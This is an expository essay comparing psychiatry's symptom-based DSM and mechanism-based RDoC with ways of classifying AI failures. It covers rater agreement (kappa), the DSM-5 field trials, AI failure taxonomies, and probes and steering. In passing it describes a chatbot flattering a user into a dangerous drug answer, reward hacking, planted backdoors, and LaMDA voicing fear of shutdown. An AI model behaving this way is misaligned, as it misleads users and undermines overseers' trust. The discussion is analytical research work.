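# Classifying by Symptom or by Mechanism: Psychiatry's DSM and RDoC as a Model for Classifying AI Failures

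## Two ways of classifying, in psychiatry and in AI

Psychiatrists can group mental disorders by what a patient reports and a clinician observes, such as low mood, sleeplessness or hearing voices. The American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) works this way. Psychiatrists can also study disorders as disturbances of underlying functions, such as the response to threat or to reward, and measure those functions on continuous scales. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) built its Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) on this approach. Similarly, researchers can group AI failures by what a system does, such as inventing a citation or flattering a user, or by whatever in its training or internal workings produced the behavior.

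Major depression shows how much classifying by symptom can differ from classifying by mechanism. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* (Fried and Nesse, 2015) sets out the nine symptoms listed in the DSM's fifth edition: depressed mood; loss of interest or pleasure; a change in weight or appetite; too little or too much sleep; agitation or slowing; fatigue; feelings of worthlessness or guilt; trouble concentrating; and recurrent thoughts of death. A diagnosis requires at least five of them, including depressed mood or loss of interest, and the symptoms must cause significant distress or impairment. Anna, an imaginary patient, has a depressed mood, eats little, lies awake, paces and is exhausted. Ben, another imaginary patient, has lost interest in everything, sleeps twelve hours a night, feels worthless, cannot concentrate and often thinks about death. Both have major depressive disorder,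 but the only item they share is sleep, and their sleep problems are opposite.

The DSM diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine listed symptoms, so any two patients share at least one if each item counts as one symptom. *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* gives this minimum. It drops to zero if insomnia and oversleeping count as different symptoms, as they do for Fried and Nesse. They count roughly 1,000 combinations of symptoms that qualify for the diagnosis, or 16,400 if every sub-symptom is listed separately.

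Suppose a woman asks two chatbots whether she can take her tablets with grapefruit, and adds that she would hate to give up the fruit. Both say yes, which is wrong for her drug. Model A's training text contained almost nothing about the drug, and its answer follows the common pattern that fruit and tablets mix safely. Model B's training text covered the interaction thoroughly, and it answers correctly when someone asks neutrally. But its later training rewarded replies that people liked, and her remark about grapefruit is enough to change its answer to yes. Someone who logs only the replies would record the same error twice, even though fixing Model A requires better information about drugs and fixing Model B requires changing what its training rewards.

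### Symptoms, mechanisms and two tests of a category

Strictly speaking, a *symptom* is something a patient reports and a *sign* is something a clinician can see, but writers on classification usually use "symptom" for both. A *syndrome* is a group of symptoms that tend to occur together and unfold in a characteristic way. A *mechanism* is the process that produces symptoms. One symptom can come from many mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychiatry* (2010) gives the examples of a cough, a sore throat and chest pain, each of which can arise from quite different biological processes.

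The same entry distinguishes two readings of the claim that psychiatry is a branch of medicine. On the minimal reading, a mental disorder is a regular cluster of symptoms with a typical course, and the label implies nothing about its causes. Emil Kraepelin, the German psychiatrist whose textbooks shaped modern diagnosis, grouped illnesses this way. On the strong reading, a real disease is a destructive process in bodily tissue, so a diagnosis that names only a cluster of symptoms is incomplete. Most of the dispute over the DSM is about which reading is right.

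Both sides judge categories by two standards. *Reliability* is whether different clinicians, or the same clinician on different days, give the same patient the same diagnosis. *Validity* is harder to define. Roughly, a valid category corresponds to something real, and the evidence for this is that it predicts cause, course or response to treatment. A category can be reliable without being valid. Clinicians could agree perfectly on which patients have surnames beginning with M, but that category would be useless for diagnosis. Reliability still matters, because a category that clinicians apply inconsistently cannot predict much.

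Defenders of the strong reading of validity ask for more than prediction. They hold that a diagnosis is valid only when it rests on a causal process that experiments can identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that experiments might show that a pattern of behavior depends on a particular brain process without showing that the pattern is a *disorder* and not merely odd or immoral. Somebody has to make that judgment. The same is true of AI models, since a refusal to answer can be a fault or exactly what the developer wanted, and no measurement of the network will settle which.

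### The DSM and RDoC

The first edition of the DSM, published in 1952, was a slim document for standardizing records, and the manual has since grown into a sprawling system, according to psychiatrist Awais Aftab's *You Aren't In The DSM*. Since the third edition, in 1980, it has defined disorders by explicit lists of criteria. More than 200 experts worked on the current version, DSM-5-TR, which came out in 2022 (American Psychiatric Association, *About DSM-5-TR*). It contains more than 300 disorders (Christensen, *Radical changes could be coming to 'psychiatry's bible'*, 2026). Psychiatrists, psychologists, other physicians, researchers and insurance companies use it (KIOS, *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*, 2026), and patients can need a diagnosis to get insurance cover or accommodations at work and school. The manual largely leaves causes out of its definitions, but that may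 change. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes a four-part assessment, with biological factors as one part, and a new name, the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual.

RDoC is a framework for researchers. NIMH, the main US funder of research on mental disorders, launched it in 2009, introduced its first five domains in articles published in 2010, and added a sixth in 2018. The domains are broad areas of functioning: negative valence (fear, threat, loss), positive valence (reward), cognition, social processes, arousal and regulation, and sensorimotor processes. Each divides into narrower *constructs*, such as attention or working memory, which researchers study from normal functioning through to severe disturbance. NIMH's *About RDoC* states that the framework is neither a diagnostic guide nor a replacement for existing ones. According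 to NIMH's *RDoC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, NIMH still funds clinical studies of DSM disorders, though for some of these studies it expects applicants to explain how they will handle the differences among patients who share a label.

The DSM and RDoC compete mainly in research. Bruce Cuthbert, who led the group that developed RDoC, grants in NIMH's *Revolutionizing the Study of Mental Disorders* that the DSM offers reliability and ease of diagnosis in medical settings. He criticizes what happened when scientists organized the search for causes around categories designed for the clinic. Sarah Morris, now head of NIMH's RDoC unit, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *RDOC at 10* how grant applications, journal articles, clinical trials and regulatory approvals all started from DSM diagnoses.

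### Two questions, not one

Comparing the DSM with RDoC raises two separate questions. The first is whether a scheme sorts by symptoms or by mechanisms. The second is whether it uses *categories*, which a person is either in or out of, or *dimensions*, on which everyone has a position. People often combine the two questions by presenting the DSM and RDoC as opposite ends of a single line, with symptoms and categories at one end and biology and dimensions at the other.

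Generalized anxiety disorder illustrates the second question. The DSM requires excessive worry, more days than not, for at least six months, along with at least three of six symptoms such as restlessness and muscle tension, and these must cause significant distress or impairment. Someone who meets the other criteria but has only two of the six symptoms does not have the disorder until a third appears. A dimensional scheme would give her a score with two symptoms and a slightly higher one with three.

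Either answer to one question can go with either answer to the other, so four kinds of scheme are possible, and real examples of all four exist.

| | **Category** (present or absent) | **Dimension** (a matter of degree) |
|---|---|---|
| **Symptom** | The DSM: a patient meets the criteria for a disorder or does not | HiTOP, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology: scores on groups of symptoms that occur together |
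| **Mechanism** | A disease defined by its infectious agent, such as general paralysis of the insane, which is a late form of syphilis | RDoC: functions such as threat response, measured from normal to abnormal |

A consortium of psychologists developed HiTOP, deriving its dimensions from statistical patterns of symptoms across populations. General paralysis was a psychiatric syndrome once common in asylums. In the early twentieth century, doctors identified syphilis as its cause and came to understand it as an infection that a patient either had or did not have.

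Whether to classify by symptom or by mechanism is a separate question from whether to use categories or dimensions, but an argument about one is easy to mistake for an argument about the other. NIMH justifies RDoC partly on the grounds that patients with one diagnosis can differ so much that their mechanisms probably differ too (*heterogeneity*), and that many patients meet the criteria for several diagnoses at once (*comorbidity*). NIMH also objects that diagnostic cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, since people just below the line closely resemble people just above it. This last objection is a good argument for dimensions but not for mechanisms, because HiTOP meets it without measuring any biology. Learning the mechanism also does not always lead to dimensions. For general paralysis, it produced a sharper category than the symptoms had. RDoC's principles assume continuity from normal to abnormal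 but allow groupings where the data show natural breaks.

The entries also fit their rows less neatly than the table suggests. RDoC belongs in the mechanism row because it classifies by which function has gone wrong, but the evidence doesn't have to be biological. Researchers who use it draw on behavior and patients' own reports as well as genes and physiology, and they define each construct jointly by its behavioral side and the neural system that carries it out. Conversely, the DSM-5's definition of a mental disorder refers to an underlying dysfunction, but for most diagnoses the manual doesn't specify what the dysfunction is.

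AI failures can fit into the same four cells. "Contains an invented citation" is a behavioral category. The percentage of a thousand questions on which a model gives in to a user's mistaken claim is a behavioral dimension. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants through the training data, is a mechanism that is either present or absent. The strength of an internal pattern linked to flattery would be a mechanism that varies by degree, but only if researchers can measure it, which requires knowing how these models work.

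### What is inside a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the two stages in which developers usually build one. In the first, *pre-training*, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news story, some computer code or a forum thread, and predicts what comes next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make the real continuation slightly more probable. After an enormous number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text, and to do that well it has to learn a good deal about arithmetic, chess and how people behave.

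After pre-training, the model will continue a conversation if someone sets one up, but it is not yet much of an assistant. In *post-training*, developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the parameters again, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Further training on a narrower set of examples is usually called *fine-tuning*. In the grapefruit example, Model A's problem comes from pre-training and Model B's from post-training.

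A model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. The activations at one layer form a vector *h*. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a *direction* in the space of possible activations, a fixed vector *v* such that *h* extends further along *v* the more the text involves the concept. They also call this direction a *feature*. One way to find features is to train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations by combining a few patterns at a time from a large stock.

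A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations. To build one for dangerous drug combinations, a researcher would collect some hundreds of questions about safe and unsafe combinations, record *h* for each, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

s = *w* · *h* + *b*

comes out positive for the unsafe ones and negative for the rest. The score for a new question is then a reading of what the activations contain, whatever the model goes on to say. If such a probe worked, it ought to give a high score for Model B while the model was telling the woman that her tablets were safe, and no clear signal for Model A.

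A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. *Steering* is a more direct test, in which the researcher replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model is running and watches whether the output changes. The value of α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α suppresses the concept. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Templeton and co-workers on features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features were strongly active on pre-training text in which people showed those traits, and injecting them into the activations made the assistant's replies sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Evidence like this is the main reason to think that a mechanism-based classification of AI failures might be possible.

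### What corresponds to what

With those terms in place, the comparison between psychiatry and AI can go row by row.

| Psychiatry | AI |
|---|---|
| Patient | Model |
| Symptom or sign | Misbehavior in the model's output |
| Patient's report of an experience | Model's statements about itself |
| Syndrome | Misbehaviors that tend to occur together |
| Biology: genes, circuits, physiology | Internals: parameters, activations, features |
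| Life history | Pre-training and post-training |
| Biomarker, a measurable biological sign of a disorder | Probe score |
| Treatment | Retraining, steering or a changed prompt |

The row for symptoms and misbehavior is fairly safe, since in both fields an observer records behavior and compares it with a norm. The first row is shakier. Marks and colleagues distinguish the network from "the Assistant", the character whose lines the network produces. They think it sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the character but are much more careful about the network. If they are right, it isn't obvious whether the network or the character corresponds to the patient. A fault in the character might call for different training examples, while a fault in the network's general ability to predict would call for a different remedy. The row on self-reports is weaker still. A clinician has some reason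 to believe a patient who says she cannot sleep, but Marks and colleagues describe assistants that refer to their own ancestors and bodies, apparently because human writers do.

The literature that draws this comparison explicitly is small and mostly recent. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) is an early example. Four works have since proposed a system. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) sorts 32 dysfunctions by behavior along seven axes and uses the psychiatric vocabulary only as an analogy. Kato (2025), in *DSA-1*, follows the DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-10 more closely, with 45 disorders in nine chapters. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, sketches a medical discipline for AI models, including a tool that "images" their internals. *M-CARE* (2026) supplies a standard format for case reports and arranges its first 20 cases by causal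 mechanism. Jeong had already described that format in *Model Medicine*, so the two are better read as one project than as independent support for each other.

Some papers that compare AI failures to mental disorders require more than an analogy. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) argues that a claim of psychopathology in an AI system needs evidence of an internal computation that holds up across different settings and causes the problem behavior when it runs. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) asks when a machine could teach psychiatrists something about a human disorder. It requires an experimenter to show that the machine's history caused the change in it, that only a process shared with people explains the change, and that this process is the proposed one rather than a rival.

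## The case for classifying by observed behavior

The modern DSM is partly a reaction against an earlier practice of building theories of cause into diagnoses. For much of the twentieth century, American psychiatrists relied on psychoanalysis, which began with Sigmund Freud and holds that symptoms express unconscious conflicts. The DSM's second edition, published in 1968, defined depressive neurosis as an excessive reaction of depression due to an internal conflict or to an identifiable event, such as losing a loved one. To apply that definition, a psychiatrist had to judge how much sadness was excessive and whether an internal conflict was at work. Psychiatrists who rejected psychoanalysis had little use for the part about internal conflict.

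Psychiatrists also disagreed about individual patients. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, a study from the early 1960s, pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients and agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54% of them, a higher rate than in comparable studies. Even when both psychiatrists said they were certain, they agreed only 81% of the time.

The US-UK Diagnostic Project began in the 1960s to explain why American hospitals recorded much more schizophrenia than British ones. When its psychiatrists interviewed new patients in New York and London using the same standard questions and definitions, most of the difference disappeared. New York doctors had been diagnosing schizophrenia in many patients whom London doctors would have called depressed or manic. In 1974 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss reanalyzed the existing studies of diagnostic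 reliability and found satisfactory agreement for only three broad categories: intellectual disability, organic brain syndromes and alcoholism.

The argument for classifying by symptom applies only while causes are unknown or disputed. Once doctors had a blood test for syphilis, they could use it to settle arguments about general paralysis. Psychiatrists had no such test for internal conflict, so including it in a definition gave them one more thing to disagree about.

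### Explicit criteria

In a 1970 paper on schizophrenia, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed that psychiatrists begin with a careful clinical description and then check whether it picks out a real illness. They would check whether patients who fit the description go on to have a similar course, and whether the disorder separates cleanly from others, runs in families, or comes with shared laboratory findings. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the American Journal of Psychiatry, summarizes their position as the principle that reliability is the first test of validity. Robins and Guze also cared about causes, and expected psychiatrists to find them by starting from groups of patients that everybody could identify.

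Their colleague John Feighner led a team that published explicit diagnostic criteria for research in 1972. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those criteria heavily influenced the DSM. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports that NIMH paid for studies that used a related set, the Research Diagnostic Criteria. NIMH therefore helped fund the method behind the DSM categories before it built RDoC to free researchers from them.

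Spitzer led the work on the DSM's third edition, DSM-III, published in 1980. Its rule for major depression, much like today's, required a minimum number of listed symptoms, present nearly every day for at least two weeks. A psychoanalyst and a drug researcher could both apply that rule without agreeing on what depression is. The manual generally named causes only where doctors had established them, as with disorders due to brain disease.

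Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which was new in 1980, is an exception because its definition requires a traumatic event, which is a cause of sorts. But a clinician can ask about an event, and other people may have witnessed it, so DSM-III could include that kind of cause without bringing back the old arguments.

### Measuring agreement: Cohen's kappa

To show that explicit criteria improved agreement, researchers needed a better measure than raw percentages, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

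Suppose two raters read the same 100 chatbot conversations and mark each one as sycophantic or not, where "sycophantic" means that the chatbot flatters the user or gives in to a mistaken claim. Their verdicts come out like this:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Rater A: no** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on 80 conversations, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.80. Each of them says "yes" 30% of the time. If they had handed out their labels at random at that rate, both would have said "yes" to 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the conversations and "no" to 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is the raters' improvement over chance as a fraction of the largest improvement possible:

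κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than chance would predict, though the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* notes that only values between 0 and 1 have a useful meaning.

Kappa also depends on how common the behavior is. Suppose sycophancy is rarer, so that both raters say "yes" to 5 conversations, both say "no" to 75, and they disagree on the other 20, with each saying "yes" to half of those as before. They still agree 80% of the time, but 75 of their 80 agreements are that no sycophancy occurred. Each rater now says "yes" to only 15% of conversations, so chance agreement rises to about 0.75 and kappa falls to about 0.22. A high percentage of agreement about a rare AI failure is therefore not good evidence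 of reliability without the kappa.

### The DSM-5 field trials

Before publishing DSM-5 in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested some of its diagnoses at eleven academic centers in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, and neither knew of any earlier diagnosis. They conducted the interviews in their usual way and then filled in a computerized checklist of criteria. The trials included patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

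That made the test harder than the DSM-IV trials of the 1990s, which used selected patients and structured interviews, and in which two clinicians often rated the same videotape. People who watch the same tape can disagree only about what they saw. With two separate interviews, the patient may also mention something on Tuesday that she left out the week before, or one doctor may ask a question that the other doesn't. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* gives these results for adults:

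| Diagnosis | Kappa | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | one site |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
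| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | about 0 | −0.04 to 0.19 |

Whether these numbers are good depends partly on whose scale is used. The trial's designers called kappas from 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and those from 0.60 to 0.79 "very good". On that scale, 14 of the 23 adult and child diagnoses with adequate samples were good or better, six were "questionable" and three were "unacceptable". David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that clinicians were clearly comfortable with the new criteria. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter to the American Journal of Psychiatry in May 2012, had objected before the results appeared that psychiatry was lowering its standards. The letter cited a study of children's skin lesions that described its own kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor".

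Clinicians' agreement on depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, was poor by any scale. The 2013 editorial called this result "obviously a problem" and blamed criteria broad enough to cover both gravely disabled patients and many people who never seek treatment. The committee responsible had kept the DSM-IV criteria and proposed a separate category for mixtures of anxiety and depression, on which clinicians agreed no better than chance.

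These results support explicit criteria less strongly than advocates would like. Clinicians using the same list of symptoms can still disagree, and agreement on a diagnosis can be high in one clinic and low in another, as it was for bipolar disorder. The two diagnoses at the top of the table suggest that agreement improves when the criteria include something concrete. Major neurocognitive disorder involves a decline in memory or thinking that a clinician can test, and PTSD involves a traumatic event. Generalized anxiety disorder requires clinicians to judge how much worry is excessive, a judgment similar to the one psychiatrists had to make about sadness in 1968.

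Depression scores were more consistent when patients rated their own symptoms at both visits, with a correlation above 0.6, according to the editorial. Consistency is easier to achieve when patients rate themselves twice than when two clinicians new to them must agree, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that much of the instability came from turning symptoms into a yes-or-no diagnosis. A dimensional scheme could record the same symptoms while avoiding this problem with categories.

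Low reliability also makes causes harder to find, because measurement error shrinks the correlations that studies observe. In the standard theory of measurement, error in a diagnosis multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the diagnosis's reliability. If kappa is taken as the reliability, and some blood marker truly correlates at 0.50 with having a disorder, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.44 when the diagnosis has a kappa of 0.78. With depression, whose kappa was 0.28, they should expect about 0.26, and they would need nearly three times as many patients to detect it. The field-trial paper's claim that a diagnosis cannot be valid without being reliable rests on this arithmetic, which applies equally to researchers who want to replace the DSM.

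### Why start with behavior in AI

The woman who asked about grapefruit got the same wrong answer from both chatbots and ran the same risk. Warning people, compensating them and deciding whether a product is fit for sale all depend first on what the system did, so for those purposes it makes sense to classify failures by behavior.

People outside a company can classify an AI failure by its observed behavior without access to the model. In October 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Anyone who read the news reports could classify the event as a mistranslation that led to an arrest. Nobody outside Facebook could inspect the model, though they could make reasonable guesses about the cause, such as too little training text in the man's dialect.

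In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor use this case to show how experts might make such guesses systematically. An annotator starts with a report from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, and labels the system's goal, here translation, which the reports nearly always reveal. She then checks what technology was involved in earlier incidents with the same goal, and uses this and her own expertise to infer the probable technology and the probable technical cause. She tags each label as "known" or "potential". About half of the labels for the first 41 incidents were only potential, which gives a fair idea of how much an outsider has to guess, even with a doctorate in machine learning.

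Comparing failure counts over time requires labels with fixed definitions. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) tested whether a new training method made small language models better at working together. It used MAST, an existing list of 14 failure modes, with the definitions and judging instructions unchanged. A language model applied the labels to conversations from trained and untrained versions. Coordination failures appeared in 67.8% of conversations without the training and 62.0% with it, and failures to verify work or stop at the right point fell from 58.8% to 53.5%. Failures of system design and specification stayed at about 88%. Another team can repeat the count on its own models without agreeing on why any of them fail.

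Auditors and regulators also need categories based on observed behavior. A rule that requires companies to report a kind of incident has to describe it in terms that companies, regulators and courts will apply in the same way. "Told a user that an unsafe drug combination was safe" meets that standard better than any current description of a model's activations. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025), the paper that presents Kato's DSA-1, urges regulators to require both pre-release "AI health checks" and diagnostic reports of known anomalies.

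### How well the AI schemes measure agreement

The DSM-III team made explicit criteria respectable by testing them, so it is fair to ask whether the AI schemes have been tested too. MAST has the best evidence so far. It covers systems in which several language models work together, for example with one writing code and another checking it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derived MAST's categories from what went wrong in 150 traces, which are full records of what the models wrote to each other during a task. The 14 failure modes fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results.

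Three annotators then labeled the same small sets of traces independently, compared their answers and rewrote the definitions that had led them to disagree. After three rounds, on 15 traces in all, they reached a kappa of 0.88. On systems they had not used to develop the definitions, they reached 0.79. Cemri and colleagues also had a language model label traces, with a kappa of 0.77.

All three figures compare well with the best diagnosis in the DSM-5 trials, but the tests were very different. The MAST annotators read identical records, like clinicians watching the same videotape, and had trained one another over three rounds. A test closer to the DSM-5 design would run each system again on the same task and give the new trace to someone who had only the written definitions. Agreement would probably drop, but it is unclear by how much. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) provides a hint. It reports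 a kappa of 0.398, using a version of the statistic for more than two raters, among four experts who judged whether cooperating agents had established shared facts before relying on them.

Replacing the human annotators with a language model makes large counts practical, but the labels can still depend on which model assigns them. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same outputs and definitions of failure, and the models still disagreed about the finer labels. The team that counted failures before and after training had also replaced MAST's original judge with a different model, so the published kappa of 0.77 does not necessarily apply to its counts.

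A reliable scheme can also leave failures out. In the case studies of *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two failures fit easily into MAST's groups. In one, agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, later agents accepted weak evidence from earlier ones and gave a confident probability. A third failure matched no single label: agents drifted to the midpoint between their estimates to reach agreement.

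Gaps like that are to be expected in a list drawn from 150 traces. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a scheme built from 3,211 failed runs, and its researchers checked how many of their labels they would have found with less data. Fifty runs were enough to find every broad category but only 81% of the 26 most specific labels. Finding 99% of those took 2,000 runs, and sycophancy was among the slowest to appear. Broad behavioral categories seem to emerge from relatively few cases, while the rare and specific ones, which may include some of the most worrying, need far more cases than most people classifying failures have.

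*Psychopathia Machinalis* covers a much wider range of failures with much less data. Its two authors started from failures that researchers already recognized, such as hallucination (confident falsehood) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). They added publicly reported incidents, looked for recurring patterns and, using psychiatry as a model, arranged these into seven axes: epistemic, cognitive, alignment, ontological (the model's account of itself), tool and interface, memetic (harmful ideas that spread), and revaluation (changes to the system's basic values).

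To test whether others could use the scheme, the researchers asked 12 colleagues to diagnose 20 short case descriptions, choosing from three dysfunctions each time. On average the raters picked the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. Because the raters' own choices determined which answer was most popular, 12 people choosing at random among three options would still pick it about 48% of the time. The researchers also report a kappa of 0.70, from one pair of the three raters who called themselves experts.

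Some case descriptions practically contain the diagnosis. In the description of the Facebook mistranslation, raters read that the system made "an apophenic causal leap", meaning it saw a pattern that wasn't there. One of the three options is "Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection", glossed as "Sees false patterns", so raters who chose it were matching a phrase to its paraphrase. With only 20 cases, at least 12 of the 32 dysfunctions were never the favored answer, so the study cannot show that anyone would recognize them.

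The same incident shows how causes get back into a scheme that officially sorts by behavior. Pittaras and McGregor tentatively attribute the mistranslation to biased and limited training data. The label "Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection" attributes it to something like paranoid thinking, without any evidence about the model. *Psychopathia Machinalis* also requires each dysfunction to have a plausible and distinct cause. It uses this requirement to distinguish "Parasymulaic Mimesis", in which a model copies disordered behavior from its training data, from "Personality Inversion", in which a contrary character emerges. An observer who sees only a hostile reply would struggle to tell which one it was. The 1968 definition of depressive neurosis had the same difficulty.

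DSA-1's creators have not yet measured agreement among raters. They reviewed incident databases, academic papers and news reports, grouped the failures by shared symptoms or causes, and wrote several drafts of the definitions with help from a language model but no panel of experts. They acknowledge that their sources overrepresent prominent cases in English and that, for some disorders, the symptoms and the formal criteria still overlap. They cite DSM-III as the example to follow and list a kappa study as a later step. Pittaras and McGregor give no agreement figure either, though they propose treating disagreement among annotators as a sign that the incident itself is opaque. Their paper also describes an older scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which records the type of harm, its severity and the groups affected, with less detail on technical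 causes.

### Agreement without validity, and labels that become things

An AI scheme could reach kappas of 0.9 in a hard test and still have uninformative labels. The field-trial paper gives the example of fever. Any two clinicians with thermometers can agree about who has one, but patients with fevers may have flu, malaria or heatstroke.

Classifying AI failures by observed behavior can be useful even if the categories don't identify causes. Hospitals can count fevers, watch for sudden rises and send feverish patients for tests because everyone means the same thing by "fever". "Contains an invented citation" could work the same way. But agreeing on a label doesn't show that everything it covers has the same cause or cure. People who share a diagnosis can differ enormously, and so, probably, can models that share a failure.

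People often treat a convenient concept as if it were a thing in the world, a mistake called *reification*. Steven Hyman, a former director of NIMH, gave the best-known account of the problem in a 2010 paper. A committee draws a boundary around some symptoms so that clinicians can talk to each other. Journals, drug regulators and funders then adopt the boundary, and researchers start to look for the gene or brain abnormality behind it. When they don't find one, they tend to conclude that they need to study more patients, and seldom that the boundary was in the wrong place. Reliability makes this worse, because a label everyone agrees on feels real.

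"Hallucination" may be going the same way in AI. Beyer (2026), in *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, complains that Microsoft and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology each have a single category for what he counts as six different errors. One is filling a gap in knowledge with something plausible, for which he recommends supplying more source material. Another is importing the wrong association from training, which he thinks more material can make worse. Beyer is a single user who wrote up his scheme with help from Anthropic's Claude, and no other rater has tested it, so his six categories may be no more valid than the single one. But his complaint seems plausible, since the two grapefruit chatbots would probably be put in the same category.

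Psychiatric names for AI failures are especially risky. In 2022 Google's chatbot LaMDA wrote that it was afraid of being turned off, and *Psychopathia Machinalis* offers "Existential Anxiety" as a diagnosis for the case. A reader who sees that label in an incident report, without the paper's caveat that it is only an analogy, may conclude that the machine was anxious. MAST's names, such as "information withholding", imply less about a machine's mental state, though "withholding" still suggests intention.

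Classification schemes can include some defenses against reification, the mistake of treating a label as a real thing. Robins and Guze kept an "undiagnosed" category for patients whose symptoms did not yet fit any diagnosis, and urged doctors to examine them again later. Pittaras and McGregor's "potential" tag similarly marks causes that are still uncertain. A scheme with neither option forces every case into a category, and the number of cases in that category then looks like a discovery. A researcher who finds a direction in a model's activations and names it "deception" can reify that label just as easily as one based on symptoms.

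## The case for classifying by mechanism

General paralysis of the insane, also called general paresis, shows what psychiatry can gain from finding a cause. In nineteenth-century asylums, a man with the disease might claim to own all the gold in the world. His speech slurred, his hands shook, his memory failed, and he usually died within a few years. In the early stages he could look much like a patient with mania, who had a better chance of recovering.

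Doctors had suspected for decades that syphilis caused general paralysis, since many patients had caught it, but so had many people who stayed sane. After August Wassermann's team developed a blood test for syphilis in 1906, doctors found that most patients with general paralysis tested positive. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis bacterium in the brains of patients who had died of general paralysis. Doctors could now separate these patients from others with grand delusions. They could also see that general paralysis was related to illnesses with very different symptoms, such as tabes dorsalis, in which syphilis damages the spinal cord and makes walking unsteady.

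The first effective treatment owed little to knowledge of the bacterium. Julius Wagner-Jauregg, a Viennese psychiatrist, had noticed that some psychotic patients improved after a fever, and in 1917 he began infecting patients with malaria. Some recovered, and some died of the malaria. Penicillin better shows how knowing the cause can help. When doctors learned in the 1940s that it cured early syphilis, they had a reason to try it on asylum patients. Nobody would have prescribed an antibiotic on the basis of delusions of wealth alone.

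Supporters of classifying by mechanism hope to repeat both results by telling apart patients who look alike and using one treatment on patients who look different but share a cause. General paralysis was an unusually easy example, though, because one bacterium causes every case.

### Why NIMH launched RDoC

NIMH's leaders, including its then director Thomas Insel, thought that psychiatry was falling behind the rest of medicine. In *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis*, Cuthbert and Insel (2013) point out that heart disease caused about 1.1 million fewer deaths in 2007 than it would have if the trend of the 1950s and 1960s had continued. Survival in one childhood leukemia rose from under 10% to over 90%. Deaths from mental illness had not fallen, and psychiatrists still had no laboratory test for diagnosing any mental illness.

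Cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease, illustrates the case for classifying by mechanism. The drug ivacaftor works very well for the roughly 4% of patients who have the faulty protein it corrects. A doctor who knew only the symptoms could not pick those patients out, and a trial that gave the drug to everyone with cystic fibrosis might well have shown no effect.

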